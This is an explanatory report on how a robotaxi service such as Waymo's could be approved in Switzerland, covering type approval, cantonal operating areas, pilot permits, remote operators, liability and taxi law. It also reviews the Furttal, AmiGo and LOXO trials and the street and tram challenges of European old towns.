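The Road Traffic Act has contained a chapter on automated vehicles since March 2025. The most important provision for robotaxis is article 25c (LexFind, *Strassenverkehrsgesetz*, in German). It allows cars that need no driver only on defined routes and requires an operator to supervise them. The canton of registration sets the routes and can add conditions in each case. Article 25d allows exceptions to the fixed routes only for small, slow vehicles. The chapter also requires a recorder that nobody can switch off.

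The word "routes" seems to fit a shuttle bus better than a taxi that drives between any two addresses. FEDRO's official commentary, *Erläuterungen VAF*, also refers to routes fixed beforehand. But the Ordinance on Automated Driving uses the broader term "Einsatzbereich" (operating area), and applicants have to describe the routes and boundaries within it. A canton could therefore approve a whole network of streets and let the car choose its path. Waymo would have to analyse all those streets in advance and ask the canton again before extending its service to another district.

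### Type approval for the car

*Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2024), the Federal Council's ordinance on automated driving, sets the technical conditions. The manufacturer declares the operational design domain, within which the driving system must handle every relevant traffic scenario, obey the traffic rules and recognise its own faults. The system must also detect the weather, the light and the road markings, and be able to make the safe stop that defines level 4. Road owners have no duty to adapt their streets to a particular system, so Waymo could not insist on clearer markings or wider lanes in the old town.

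Switzerland leaves most of the technical checking to other countries. To get Swiss type approval, a driverless car needs an EU whole-vehicle approval from an authority in the EU or the European Economic Area. The EU's detailed requirements for driverless systems are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which Switzerland has adopted. Switzerland also recognises approvals of driving systems under United Nations regulations if they come from a country in the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. These approvals cover only the driving system, so the car still needs the EU whole-vehicle approval.

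The manufacturer also needs valid certificates for how it manages cybersecurity (UN Regulation 155), software updates (UN Regulation 156) and safety in general (the EU regulation). If a certificate lapses, the cars it covers are not allowed to drive themselves until the manufacturer has a valid one again. Each car is subject to the rules in force when it first goes on the road, but the transport department can apply newer rules to older cars to avert a danger, for instance after a car of that type has injured someone while driving itself.

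These rules make Waymo's work in Munich useful for Zurich, even though Switzerland has a separate procedure. If Waymo obtains an EU whole-vehicle approval for its German service, it will also meet the main Swiss requirement for the car, but a national German permit alone won't be enough. The Californian permits don't count as type approval.

The ordinance offers a way around the EU approval, though it looks narrow. Article 11 excludes the usual exemptions from type approval, but article 50 allows FEDRO to depart from article 11 in special individual cases and set alternative requirements if the applicant proves a comparable level of safety. At the request of a manufacturer or importer, FEDRO can also accept the manufacturer's declaration of conformity with a test report, as long as the tests followed the international rules that Switzerland recognises. An American company with a long driving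 record but no EU approval might well try this, but the record alone would not be enough. Waymo would have to repeat or document its tests by EU or UN methods.

### Approval of the streets

Once the company has a suitable car, it can apply for an operating area. The applicant must intend to be the vehicles' registered holder, and must either live in Switzerland or be a company with a registered office or branch there. Waymo Switzerland GmbH meets the residence condition, and a Swiss branch of the American company would have met it too.

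The canton where the cars are based handles the application. If Waymo kept its cars in a depot in the city of Zurich, that would be the canton of Zurich. If it chose a cheaper site in neighbouring Aargau, Aargau would handle the application but would need Zurich's consent for every street in Zurich.

The applicant has to describe the area and its difficult spots and compare them with the car's operational design domain. The manufacturer or its authorised importer has to confirm that the car can handle them. The applicant also has to explain how its operators will work, confirm a reliable radio link throughout the area, and promise to pass safety information to FEDRO.

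FEDRO explains the procedure in directives that have been in force since 1 January 2026, ASTRA's *Weisungen über die Genehmigung von Einsatzbereichen für führerlose Fahrzeuge* (2025). They are not legally binding, and each canton decides how far to follow them. They come with an assessment tool, for now an Excel file, that takes the canton through three steps:

1. The canton checks whether the documents are complete and whether the requested area lies within the car's operational design domain.
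2. It divides the area into junctions and stretches of road and rates how critical each one is. The rating includes places that people manage easily but that are hard for a driving system.
3. It checks whether the car can cope with each type of junction and stretch, and looks separately at the difficult ones.

In the last step, the canton relies mainly on the manufacturer's confirmation, which should refer to the type approval. The canton does not test the car, and it generally cannot demand drives on the streets in question before it decides. This keeps the work manageable for a small administration, but it requires a lot of trust in the manufacturer and the foreign authority that approved the car. If some evidence is missing but nothing suggests that the car would fail, the canton can still approve the area and require close monitoring at the start.

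### Who can say no

The canton of registration decides whether to grant permission. Other cantons must consent for their own territory, and FEDRO must consent for national roads, which include the motorways. The canton only has to consult the municipalities, and need not consult those the cars would cross solely on a motorway. It also consults the Federal Office of Transport if the service involves federally licensed passenger transport. Cantonal law determines whether a municipality can appeal. Under the regular approval procedure, the city of Zurich could therefore object to a robotaxi service, but it would have no veto.

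A canton must refuse to approve an area unless the applicant shows that the cars will handle it by themselves, keep traffic safe and flowing, and take enough account of cyclists and pedestrians. The service must also have enough qualified operators, with proper workplaces and a connection to the passengers at all times.

Even a company that meets all these conditions can be refused on local grounds. The ordinance mentions transport planning, traffic flow, the continued operation of public transport and the quality of life in residential areas. ASTRA's examples are unwanted extra traffic, overburdened parking and stopping places, and a route through the middle of a quiet neighbourhood. The canton decides how much weight to give such reasons. If these reasons rule out an area, it can turn Waymo down there without carrying out the safety assessment.

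Cantons can also take milder measures, such as limiting the hours of operation, requiring a lower speed, reducing the number of cars per operator or restricting trips without passengers. A limit on empty trips would matter to Waymo, whose Californian cars drive nearly half their miles without a rider. Waymo would probably have to keep more cars waiting near its customers, which would take up parking space.

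After approval, the canton publishes the operating area in its official gazette. In most cantons, an appeal normally stops the service from starting until the appeal is decided. The canton can consider letting the service start sooner, but only if the delay would do the company irreparable harm that outweighs other interests such as road safety. FEDRO warns in its directives that the cars' technology may change so much during an appeal that the approval needs a complete revision.

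The canton has to suspend its approval if the cars directly endanger traffic or if their repeated odd manoeuvres hold up traffic considerably. A large increase in the fleet or an extension from city streets to motorways will usually need a new application. Waymo could start with a small area and a few cars, but it would have to go through much of the procedure again before it grew to the size of its American services.

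### Why 1 March 2028 matters

Article 51 of the ordinance allows the cantons to put off assessing applications for an operating area until three years after the ordinance came into force. Until then, applicants have no right to an assessment. From 1 March 2028, every canton must have appointed an authority for the task and must assess the applications it receives.

A canton has been able to approve driverless taxis since March 2025. Until 1 March 2028, it can agree to assess an application early or create an earlier right to assessment in its own law. After that date it must assess applications, but it may still refuse them, and the articles on operating areas set no deadline for its decision.

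The canton of Zurich started one of the current pilot projects, which suggests some openness to the technology. But a canton that supports a trial with known partners may still want to wait before taking on a first full application. FEDRO advises companies that want to apply before March 2028 to ask the authority whether it is willing and able to assess their case.

The directives also recommend that authorities keep such enquiries confidential. Waymo could therefore have spoken to the canton of Zurich without this becoming public, even though FEDRO said in August that it had heard nothing from the company. An early talk would be worthwhile because the authority is generally bound by what it tells a company, unless it adds a reservation or the eventual application differs from what was discussed.

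Probably no canton has approved an area since Sauvain's article in August 2026. The canton would have had to publish its decision, and the applicant would have needed either a special exception from FEDRO or a type-approved car, and no car had type approval in August.

### The pilot permit

Under article 25h of the Road Traffic Act, FEDRO can allow trials that depart from the usual traffic rules, as long as all road users remain safe. It can also let the canton decide on a regional trial. FEDRO's *Pilot schemes* requires a trial to produce new knowledge about the technology or its use. Under the stricter application guide, ASTRA's *Guida automatizzata* (2026), FEDRO rejects applications if the same knowledge could be gained without automated vehicles.

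This condition may be awkward for Waymo. Its cars already carry the public in many American cities, so a trial showing only that a robotaxi can pick up passengers would add little. Waymo could instead study how its cars handle Zurich's trams, hills or winters, though Uber and WeRide may have covered some of these questions by then if they get a permit first. FEDRO has considerable discretion here, and it could probably find something new in a different company's technology.

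The guide requires liability insurance of 100 million francs, analyses of technical and cyber risks, and training for everyone with a safety role. For an area with more than ten kilometres of route, the applicant must also supply video recordings and a map showing speed limits, gradients, narrow sections and other details. Test results or approval documents from foreign authorities can reduce the work, so documents from Munich might help here even if they don't amount to an EU approval.

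Before it grants the permit, FEDRO wants to see a basic test on a closed site with a safety driver at the wheel. On public roads the trial then proceeds in stages:

1. A safety driver watches the system and can take over at any time. The project records every intervention and treats it as potentially critical.
2. The company can add an intermediate stage in which the supervisor sits elsewhere in the car or in a control centre. This person can still intervene and watches only one vehicle.
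3. Before the company removes everyone who can intervene, the car must have handled all the traffic situations in its area often enough without human help over a set period, for example three months. A designated technical service tests it up to the maximum speed, and FEDRO carries out its own checks on a closed site.
4. A remote operator, who may look after several cars, supervises the service. This person can suggest manoeuvres to a car that has stopped but cannot drive it.

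FEDRO can extend the test period in stage 3 if the results are not good enough. Some projects are still at an early stage. AmiGo, a minibus-style service, has been driving in automated mode with safety drivers aboard since 1 June 2026, according to PostAuto's *AmiGo project update summer 2026* (2026).

A pilot permit expires after a set time, and significant changes to the project may require a new one. FEDRO gets access to all the trial data it needs, while protecting business secrets. The company has to log its kilometres, driving times and critical events, send an interim report every six months, and deliver a final report within six months of the trial's end. FEDRO publishes the reports, which would be an advantage of a trial for Zurich because robotaxi companies have been reluctant to disclose how often their cars need help.

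A city can only comment on a regular application, but it could block a pilot on its own streets, because a pilot applicant needs written consent from the owner of every road it wants to use, including municipalities.

| | Regular route | Pilot permit |
|---|---|---|
| FEDRO | Must consent for national roads | Decides, and must consent for national roads |
| Canton of registration | Decides | Helps to check the vehicle, issues number plates, and must consent for its own roads |
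| Other cantons | Must consent for their territory | Must consent for their own roads |
| Municipalities | The canton hears them | Must consent for their own roads |
| Police | The canton should involve them | The applicant must prove that it has involved them |

The October motion in Zurich's city parliament against robotaxis could therefore have more effect on a trial than on a permanent service. If the city refused consent to a trial, Waymo would have to avoid the city's roads or wait for the regular approval process, in which the canton could overrule the city.

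### Operators in Switzerland

Waymo would have to change how it organises its remote staff. A person must supervise a driverless car whenever it is in operation, and under the Swiss Federal Council's rules this operator must work in Switzerland. Operators need a driving licence for the type of vehicle and training offered by the manufacturer or, in some cases, the importer, and they must meet the same sobriety standard as professional drivers. Like the technical supervisors in Germany, they check the manoeuvres the car proposes and switch off its driving system if necessary. They must speak to the passengers after a safety stop and call the police if the car is involved in an accident on a public road.

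Waymo's centres in the Philippines and the United States could not provide these operators. In a pilot, the connection must also have a delay of less than 0.2 seconds when a car requests help from an operator. Waymo's American centres would meet this limit, but its connection from the Philippines is too slow. A centre in Zurich should easily meet the limit. Staff costs are a bigger concern, because Swiss wages are high and the centre would serve only a small fleet at first.

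The ordinance sets no maximum number of cars per operator. At Waymo's February ratio of about 43 cars per person, a Zurich fleet of 100 cars would need three people on duty, or roughly 15 employees to cover all hours of the week. The canton could require more people. The law requires supervision but does not specify how closely an operator has to watch each car, and Waymo's practice of not watching its cars continuously might not satisfy the canton.

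In a pilot, a remote driver may move a car at no more than 6 km/h, and only as far as the next safe place to stop or resume automated driving. If a stranded car blocks traffic and a remote driver can't move it, its keeper must call a towing or breakdown service immediately.

### Who pays after a crash

The usual liability of a vehicle's keeper also applies to driverless cars. It is strict, so victims do not have to prove that the keeper did anything wrong, and it covers property damage as well as injuries. The applicant for an operating area must intend to be the keeper, so the keeper would be Waymo Switzerland GmbH if it applied in its own name.

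Vischer's *Automated Driving* (2026), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, shows who pays for a crash using the example of a fictional taxi that causes one after a faulty software update. The insurer compensates the victims. The insurer examines the data from the car's recorder and finds that the keeper had installed the update correctly, so it claims the money back from the car manufacturer and the software supplier. If the keeper had neglected its duties, the insurer could have claimed from the keeper.

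With a Waymo car, the Swiss GmbH's insurer could bring such a claim against the American parent. Vischer treats software as a product under Swiss liability law, as most legal scholars do. On that view, the parent could have to pay for a software error even if the Swiss company had done everything right.

Passengers are not liable for damage caused by the car and can claim for their own injuries. The operator has no special civil liability. A mistake by an employee in the control centre would probably count as the keeper's mistake. Deliberate breaches of an operator's duties can lead to a fine, and general criminal law can also apply to the operator and the companies. Vischer notes that a company is normally criminally liable only when its poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a particular person.

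The recorder matters in all these cases because there is no driver to question. It must log collisions, serious faults, emergency manoeuvres, the operator's commands and any break in the connection. It also stores the software version, so investigators could check whether an update came before the crash. These rules do not require the recorder to keep video, so investigators might still need the car's camera footage to find out why the car failed to detect a cyclist.

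### Taxi law or public transport law

Approval of the car and the streets does not include permission to sell rides. For cars that nobody drives with conventional controls, the ordinance waives the permit that professional drivers normally need to carry passengers and the rules on their working and rest times. The company must still comply with federal and cantonal transport law, which ASTRA expects to be highly relevant because most driverless vehicles will probably be used commercially.

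Under the application guide, a pilot that runs as a public transport service needs a passenger transport concession from the Federal Office of Transport, while one that carries passengers commercially in a small vehicle needs a taxi licence from the canton or possibly the municipality. A robotaxi that people book individually fits the taxi category better. Waymo would be more likely to need the federal concession if it operated as part of the local public transport network, with set stops or times.

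The category also affects the choice of car. Public transport vehicles must be accessible to wheelchair users, and without a staff member aboard to help with a ramp, they must provide level boarding. An ordinary Jaguar cannot do this. The Ojai's flat floor would help, but a wheelchair also needs a space of 130 by 75 centimetres and room to turn.

Zurich's cantonal law on taxis and limousine services, in force since 2024, separates taxis, which may wait at public ranks, from cars that customers book in advance. Waymo's app service resembles the second group. But the law was written for human drivers, so the canton would probably have to clarify how its requirements apply to a driverless car. The taxi licence is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the authority that approves the operating area has to coordinate its decision with the transport authorities.

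### A service from the city to the airport

Suppose Waymo wanted to serve the whole city of Zurich and the airport in Kloten, with a motorway between them and a depot in the canton. On the regular route it would need these decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval of the car and its driving system | An authority in the EU or the European Economic Area | No fixed date |
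| Swiss type approval | FEDRO | After the EU approval |
| Operating area in Zurich and Kloten | The canton, after hearing both municipalities | Right to an assessment from 1 March 2028, or earlier if the canton agrees |
| Use of the motorway | FEDRO, by consenting to that part of the area | During the canton's assessment |
| Licence to carry paying passengers | The canton or possibly a municipality | Alongside the operating area |
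| Registration and number plates | The canton's road traffic office | After approval of the operating area |

No other canton would have a say. Opfikon, which lies between the city and the airport, would have no right to be heard if the cars only passed through on the motorway. If FEDRO refused the motorway, the canton could still approve the rest of the area, and Waymo could ask to use ordinary roads through Opfikon instead. Using ordinary roads may be the more realistic plan, since Waymo took its cars off all American freeways in November 2026. The journey would be slower, and Opfikon would have a right to be heard.

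For a pilot on the same roads, Waymo would first need written consent from Zurich, Kloten and any other road owner, which might include the airport. It can request this consent and apply to FEDRO at any time. The guide advises applicants to allow plenty of time but doesn't say how long processing takes. Even if FEDRO granted a permit by 1 January 2027, three months without interventions would put the first ride without a safety driver in April 2027 at the earliest. The ride could come later, because Waymo is not known to have applied and would still have to pass the tests on closed sites.

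The estimate of a Zurich opening in spring 2028, based on Waymo's schedule in Munich, therefore depends on the approval route. If the canton first looked at an application on 1 March 2028, a public service could hardly open that spring. To open by then, Waymo would need a pilot permit, or a canton willing to start work on the application well before it has to.

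## Who is already testing robotaxis in Switzerland, and how far have they come?

Two Swiss projects are testing robotaxis on public roads, one in the Furttal, a valley just outside the city of Zurich, and the other, PostBus's AmiGo, in eastern Switzerland. In autumn 2026, both still had safety drivers at the wheel. The Furttal cars have carried the public since 28 September, while PostBus plans to open AmiGo in early 2027. Uber and WeRide also want to run commercial robotaxis in Greater Zurich, but they will miss their target of starting in 2026.

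ASTRA's *Übersicht über abgeschlossene Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026), the federal list of pilot trials as of 18 June, contains 16 completed trials and four current ones. In the oldest, the telecoms company Swisscom tested a car in Zurich for about 14 days in 2015. Ten of the completed trials used shuttle buses. Three of the current trials are in the table, and the fourth involves a bus in the old town of Arbon.

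| | Furttal (iamo) | AmiGo | LOXO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Cantons of Zurich and Aargau | Cantons of St Gallen and both Appenzells | City of Bern |
| Carries | Passengers | Passengers | Goods |
| Vehicles | Up to 4 Nissan Ariyas | 5 Apollo RT6 cars at first, later 25 | A converted VW ID. Buzz Cargo |
| Driving technology | WeRide | Baidu | LOXO |
| Road network | 221 km | 610 km | 67 km |
| Stops | About 460 in 9 municipalities | Fixed stops in 16 municipalities | 14 transfer points |
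| Top speed in automated mode | 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Permit | 5 November 2025 to 30 November 2029 | 28 May 2026 to 30 June 2029 | 2 September 2024 to 31 October 2026 |
| Latest known phase | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Four phases, and the staff they need

Both robotaxi trials have to go through the same four phases:

1. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of each car and watches the system. By the end of the phase, the organisers must prove that the cars can do all the driving safely without human help.
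2. The safety driver leaves the car, and one remote operator per car watches it continuously.
3. Two operators look after four cars.
4. Each operator looks after more cars. The Furttal plan allows up to four per operator, while FEDRO's list gives no figure for AmiGo.

The ratios matter a good deal for the cost of a service. AmiGo's planned fleet of 25 cars would need the following staff on each shift, if the Furttal limit also applied to it in phase 4:

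| Phase | Supervision | Calculation | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One safety driver per car | 25 ÷ 1 | 25 |
| 2 | One remote operator per car | 25 ÷ 1 | 25 |
| 3 | Two operators for four cars | 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 | 13 |
| 4 | One operator for up to four cars | 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25 | 7 |

If the operators always worked in pairs, phases 3 and 4 would need 14 and eight people.

Taking the driver out of the car therefore saves no labour until phase 3, because in phase 2 the 25 people just move from the cars to a control centre. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so a 24-hour service with 25 cars would need roughly 125 employees in phase 2, 65 in phase 3 and 35 in phase 4.

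Even in phase 4, a Swiss operator would oversee about a tenth as many cars as one of Waymo's remote workers, who only provide guidance when a car requests it. If FEDRO applied the Furttal limit to a Waymo pilot, a fleet of 100 cars would need 25 operators on duty, compared with three at Waymo's ratio.

### The Furttal trial opened late, with drivers aboard

The Swiss Transit Lab runs the Furttal trial, called iamo ("intelligent automated mobility"), with the cantons of Zurich and Aargau and Swiss Federal Railways. The lab tested an automated bus in Schaffhausen until February 2025, but at no more than 30 km/h in automated mode. The Furttal cars may drive at up to 80 km/h, fast enough for country roads.

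The project team began testing in summer 2025 by mapping the roads. It also tested how the cars handled cyclists, pedestrians and unexpected obstacles on private ground. When FEDRO approved automated driving that November, the team planned several weeks of training drives and then tests without safety drivers, according to Swissinfo's *Road clear for Swiss self-driving car project*. Public rides were due from the first half of 2026, as Sauvain reported in *The iamo automated mobility pilot granted approval by the FEDRO*.

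The trial fell about three months behind this timetable. In the first half of 2026, the cars still had a supervisor aboard and carried no passengers, according to ITAS, a German research institute surveying about 18,000 Furttal residents for the project. The public could use the cars from Monday 28 September, according to *Hier kannst du ab Montag selbstfahrende Autos nutzen* (Frank, 2026).

The more important delay is in removing the safety drivers. Under FEDRO's list of phases, passengers were to ride only from phase 2, after the drivers had left the cars. The organisers instead opened the service to the public with a driver still behind the wheel, so the launch doesn't mean the trial has reached phase 2. SATW reported earlier in the year that the cars would carry passengers without a driver before the end of 2026. This now looks very unlikely, because driverless rides need further approval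 from FEDRO, and none had been reported by early December.

The Furttal experience also makes a quick Waymo pilot less plausible. The April 2027 date for Waymo's first ride without a safety driver was based on only three months of tests. The Furttal cars had been allowed to drive themselves for almost 11 months when the service opened, and they still had safety drivers. Waymo has more experience than most companies, but it would have to produce its own evidence on Swiss roads.

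The service is also much smaller than the permit allows. Le News' *Switzerland’s first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026) describes three cars that serve about 100 stops in Boppelsen, Dänikon, Hüttikon and Otelfingen, all in the canton of Zurich. They run daily from 1pm to 5pm and carry up to three people each, with the front passenger seat left empty. Pascal Kern, who heads the canton's Office for Mobility, says the authorities want to introduce the technology gradually.

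The Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility (SAAM) lists Buchs, Dällikon and Regensdorf as the next municipalities. It also lists minibuses for 2026, but in October Le News still described them as a plan for later.

Swiss Transit Lab puts the road network at about 110 kilometres and FEDRO puts it at 221, although both count about 460 stops. FEDRO may have counted each direction of a road separately, which would explain why its figure is almost exactly double.

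Passengers booked about 100 rides in the Furttal service's first month (Rychlewska, 2026, *Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten*). Rychlewska calls this brisk use, but it is only a little more than three rides a day. That is about one ride per car per day, compared with an average of roughly 18 for Waymo's cars. Much of the difference comes from the Furttal service's short hours, and a new service in four villages is a poor test of demand in a city.

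A ride costs 4.70 francs plus 0.38 francs per kilometre, so ten kilometres cost 8.50 francs, compared with about 44 in an ordinary Zurich taxi. The low fare doesn't show that robotaxis are cheap to run. Even if all 100 rides had been ten kilometres long, the fares would have totalled 850 francs, enough to pay three safety drivers for a few days at most.

Le News calls the tests "largely uneventful". One known exception is a collision on 26 February 2026, when another vehicle hit a Furttal test car from behind in a traffic queue, injuring nobody. The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal* summarises a FEDRO document about the collision, released under the Freedom of Information Act. The document does not record whether the car was driving itself, but a car standing in a queue can do little to avoid such a crash.

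### AmiGo is larger but has not opened yet

AmiGo is the more ambitious trial. PostBus, the bus company of Swiss Post, runs it with Apollo Go, the robotaxi business of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Passengers will book rides on demand and may share them with others going the same way. The service area covers 80 square kilometres, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post’s self-driving taxis to carry passengers from 2027*. With all 25 cars, AmiGo would have about as many cars per square kilometre as some of Waymo's newly opened American services, though it would serve the countryside.

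The cars have driven themselves since 1 June 2026, four days after the permit began. Safety drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to intervene. A reporter rode in one of the cars in Altstätten, a town in the Rhine valley, for Südostschweiz's *Automomes Fahren* (2026). Residents could not yet use the cars as a taxi service, although the article describes robotaxis as practically part of everyday life there. That may be true of seeing them on the road.

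AmiGo has not missed a published deadline so far. Its next is the first opening to the public, which Sauvain puts at early 2027. PostBus also expects to start regular operations in 2027, with up to 25 cars and no safety drivers.

If AmiGo followed FEDRO's phases strictly, it would have to complete phase 1 before carrying passengers. To open in March 2027, it would have to do so in about nine months, less time than the Furttal trial had already spent in phase 1 when it opened. PostBus could probably still open on time if it kept the safety drivers, as the Furttal organisers did. Running 25 cars without them before the end of 2027 would be much harder.

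AmiGo can start "regular operations" without completing the regular legal route, because PostBus can keep running the cars under its pilot permit until the end of June 2029. The regular route requires type approval, and AmiGo's cars have only individual approvals.

FEDRO's plan allows a remote driver to steer a stuck AmiGo car off the road by the shortest path, in steps of 50 centimetres and at no more than 5 km/h. This should be enough to clear a lane, but a car in the middle of a large junction could hold up traffic for a while.

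On 10 November 2026, a reversing vehicle touched a moving AmiGo car, and at least one person was injured. The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle* reports that the safety driver was driving the AmiGo car manually at the time, so the collision is not evidence of how well Baidu's system drives. The FEDRO document doesn't specify who was hurt or how badly.

### Deliveries in Bern with nobody at the wheel

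The delivery trial in Bern has gone further than either robotaxi trial. In May 2026, FEDRO allowed the trial's automated van to drive with nobody behind the wheel. The start-up LOXO and the haulier Planzer use the van to take goods from Planzer's depot to 14 transfer points, where small electric vehicles pick them up for the last part of the journey.

A safety attendant moved to the front passenger seat and could stop the van with an emergency button, while a remote supervisor watched the journey. The van would drive without a safety attendant aboard only in phase 3. The Furttal and AmiGo plans have no intermediate stage with an attendant in the passenger seat, so their step from phase 1 to phase 2 is larger.

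LOXO took about 20 months from the start of its permit to get the driver out of the driver's seat. At the same pace, the Furttal trial would reach that point in July 2027 and AmiGo in early 2028. WeRide and Baidu might be faster because they have far more driving experience abroad. But LOXO's task was easier in one respect, because people worry less about entrusting a parcel to an autonomous vehicle than about getting in themselves, as Björn Lindner of Planzer told SATW.

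SATW calls the empty driver's seat a first in Europe, but this is doubtful because FEDRO's plan for an earlier LOXO trial, in Ebikon in 2022 and 2023, included phases without a safety attendant. The list doesn't show whether that trial reached those phases.

In the first few weeks of phase 2, the van made no emergency stops apart from deliberate tests, according to Lindner. When the software was unsure, the remote supervisor resolved the situation. Lindner sees the mobile network as a main difficulty, because it doesn't provide a stable connection with enough bandwidth everywhere. Poor connections would also affect robotaxis, particularly once one operator has to follow several cars.

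On 19 May, a remotely driven LOXO vehicle touched a parked vehicle while reversing into a space, causing minor damage, according to The Machine Record's *A remotely driven LOXO test vehicle touched a parked vehicle*. A safety driver behind the wheel did not prevent it. One parking accident is weak evidence, but it supports FEDRO's decision to limit remote driving to very low speeds in the robotaxi trials.

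It is unclear whether the Bern trial is still running. According to FEDRO's June list, the permit was due to end on 31 October 2026, and no extension was publicly known by early December.

Two shuttle buses with WeRide's technology have run at Zurich Airport with no safety driver aboard since early September 2026, supervised from a remote control room, according to Zurich Airport's *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board* (2026). They stay on the airport's premises, where the operator has far more control over traffic than anyone has on a city street. WeRide's system can evidently manage without a driver under those conditions, but this is only modest evidence that it could do so in the Furttal or central Zurich.

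### Uber and WeRide will miss their 2026 start

Uber announced its Zurich plans before it named a partner. On 5 February 2026, it promised that customers would be able to book robotaxis there that year, according to Ziegler (2026) in *As early as this year Uber brings self-driving robotaxis to Zurich*. On 17 June, Uber and WeRide announced a joint commercial service for Greater Zurich, also due to start in 2026.

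Customers would book the cars in the Uber app. WeRide would supply the driving technology, and Rydera would manage the fleet. The partners want to add cars gradually and later run the service without drivers in core urban areas, according to *WeRide, Uber plan Swiss robotaxi debut in Greater Zurich* (Vimal, 2026). They have not published a fleet size or a map of the service area.

The June plan was subject to FEDRO's approval, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *WeRide and Uber set sights on bringing Robotaxi services to Zurich* (2026). In August, the NZZ found that Uber had not applied. This was consistent with the plan but made its timetable doubtful, because less than five months remained for the application, the tests and the launch.

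On 16 October, Kleinschmidt (2026) reported in *Das Zürcher Robotaxi von Uber verzögert sich* that Uber's robotaxis would not come to Zurich in 2026 after all and that Uber had still not applied to the federal government for approval. No later application was publicly known by early December.

A report that covers only Uber doesn't completely rule out an application for the project, because WeRide or Rydera could apply in its own name. But even an application in October would have been too late for a start in 2026.

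WeRide's involvement in the Furttal may have made Uber's Zurich project look further along than it was. Südostschweiz's *Uber plant Robotaxi-Start in Zürich* (2026) reported that WeRide had held a permit for driverless test runs there since late 2025. But FEDRO lists the Swiss Transit Lab as the trial's organiser, and the permit covers only a defined area and requires safety drivers in phase 1. WeRide can apply what it has learned about Swiss roads, but Uber's service needs its own permit.

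The Furttal trial let people book autonomous taxis in an app before Uber's planned service, which also uses WeRide's technology. The same article suggested that Uber's plan could make Zurich the first Swiss region to offer such bookings.

The partners have moved faster elsewhere. They already run fully driverless commercial services in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. They announced their plans for Madrid only about two weeks before those for Zurich, and they had their Spanish permit by 10 September, as Popa (2026) reported in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*. A general lack of technology or money therefore probably doesn't explain the delay in Zurich. The partners may have put Madrid first, or found the Swiss requirements harder to meet than they expected.

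If they received a Swiss permit on 1 January 2027 and then took as long to open to the public as the Furttal trial did, they would open in late November 2027, still with safety drivers. WeRide's local experience could shorten that time, and denser traffic could lengthen it.

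## Are Europe's old cities really the biggest hurdle?

Old streets make driving harder for robotaxis, but they explain only a small part of Europe's delay. Waymo's cars drive without safety drivers on the steep, crowded streets of San Francisco, while the cars that serve Swiss villages and country roads still have them. The delay seems to come more from the slow work of proving to an authority that a particular car is safe. Narrow lanes may matter more later, when companies try to send driverless cars into the oldest districts.

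### What the magazine argued

The claim comes from Industriemagazin's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis*, published in Austria on 6 August 2026. Its headline calls Europe's old cities "zur größten Hürde" (the biggest hurdle), but the article presents Europe as the industry's hardest test because of its strict rules and open questions of liability as well as its narrow streets. It also notes that Waymo, Volkswagen, Uber and newer AI companies are pushing into the European market anyway.

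The argument is reasonable overall, since a driving system that works on broad avenues under one country's rules may well fail in medieval lanes under another's. But the headline names only one of three hurdles, and each needs a different remedy. Engineers can improve software or build narrower cars, but only lawmakers and authorities can change rules or settle who pays after a crash.

Liability looks like the smallest problem. In Switzerland and Germany, the vehicle keeper's insurer pays victims without proof of fault, and the companies can argue about who bears the final cost while the service runs. The remaining problems, the streets and the rules, are hard to separate completely, since an authority may be strict because the streets are difficult.

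### Streets where two cars cannot pass

Suppose a street is 5.5 metres wide and cars parked along one side take up 2 metres, leaving 3.5. Waymo's Jaguar is about 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors, so two would need at least 4.2 metres to pass each other. One has to wait before the narrow stretch or reverse out of it.

A single Jaguar has 1.4 metres to spare in this street. If an oncoming cyclist takes up 80 centimetres, only 60 centimetres remain for the gaps between the kerb, the cyclist, the robotaxi and the parked cars. The robotaxi should therefore wait for the cyclist as well. Its driving system has to measure the free width to within a few centimetres, check for oncoming traffic before the car enters, and estimate whether the oncoming driver or cyclist will wait.

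The situation is harder when two cars have already met. If the nearest free space is 15 metres behind the robotaxi and 50 metres behind the other car, the robotaxi would need 11 seconds to reverse to its space at 5 km/h, and the other car 36 seconds. Swiss traffic rules normally require the car nearer to a passing place to reverse, so the robotaxi should do so. If a delivery van has pulled up behind it, the robotaxi can't reverse, and it and the two drivers have to find another solution.

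People usually manage this with a wave or a flash of the headlights, which The Irish Times (2026) calls an "unspoken language". A robotaxi may recognise a wave, but it has few ways to reply that a stranger would understand.

Two robotaxis from the same company can also get stuck. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two driverless Waymos that met in a street wide enough for only one car. Both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past each other, which the person who posted the clip called "10 minutes of amusement". Identical software may contribute to such standoffs, because two cars following the same cautious rule can both wait and then both move. This should be the easiest kind of standoff to fix, since Waymo knows where all its cars are and could tell one to back up, which it can't do with other people's vehicles.

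### Trams

A tram can't steer around an obstacle, and its steel wheels grip the rails much less well than tyres grip a road. The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, typical values give these distances, not counting the time the driver takes to react:

| | Deceleration | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Car, hard braking on a dry road | 8 m/s² | 12 m |
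| Tram, emergency braking | 3 m/s² | 32 m |
| Tram, normal braking | 1.2 m/s² | 80 m |

Emergency braking can also throw standing passengers to the floor, so a tram driver can't use it as freely as a car driver can. Swiss law therefore requires other vehicles to clear the tracks for a tram, and gives trams priority even over pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights.

A robotaxi therefore has to identify where the rails run, leave them when a tram approaches from behind, and not pull out in front of one. Slowing down or stopping is usually the safe choice when a driving system cannot reliably identify what it has detected, but on tracks shared with trams it can cause a crash.

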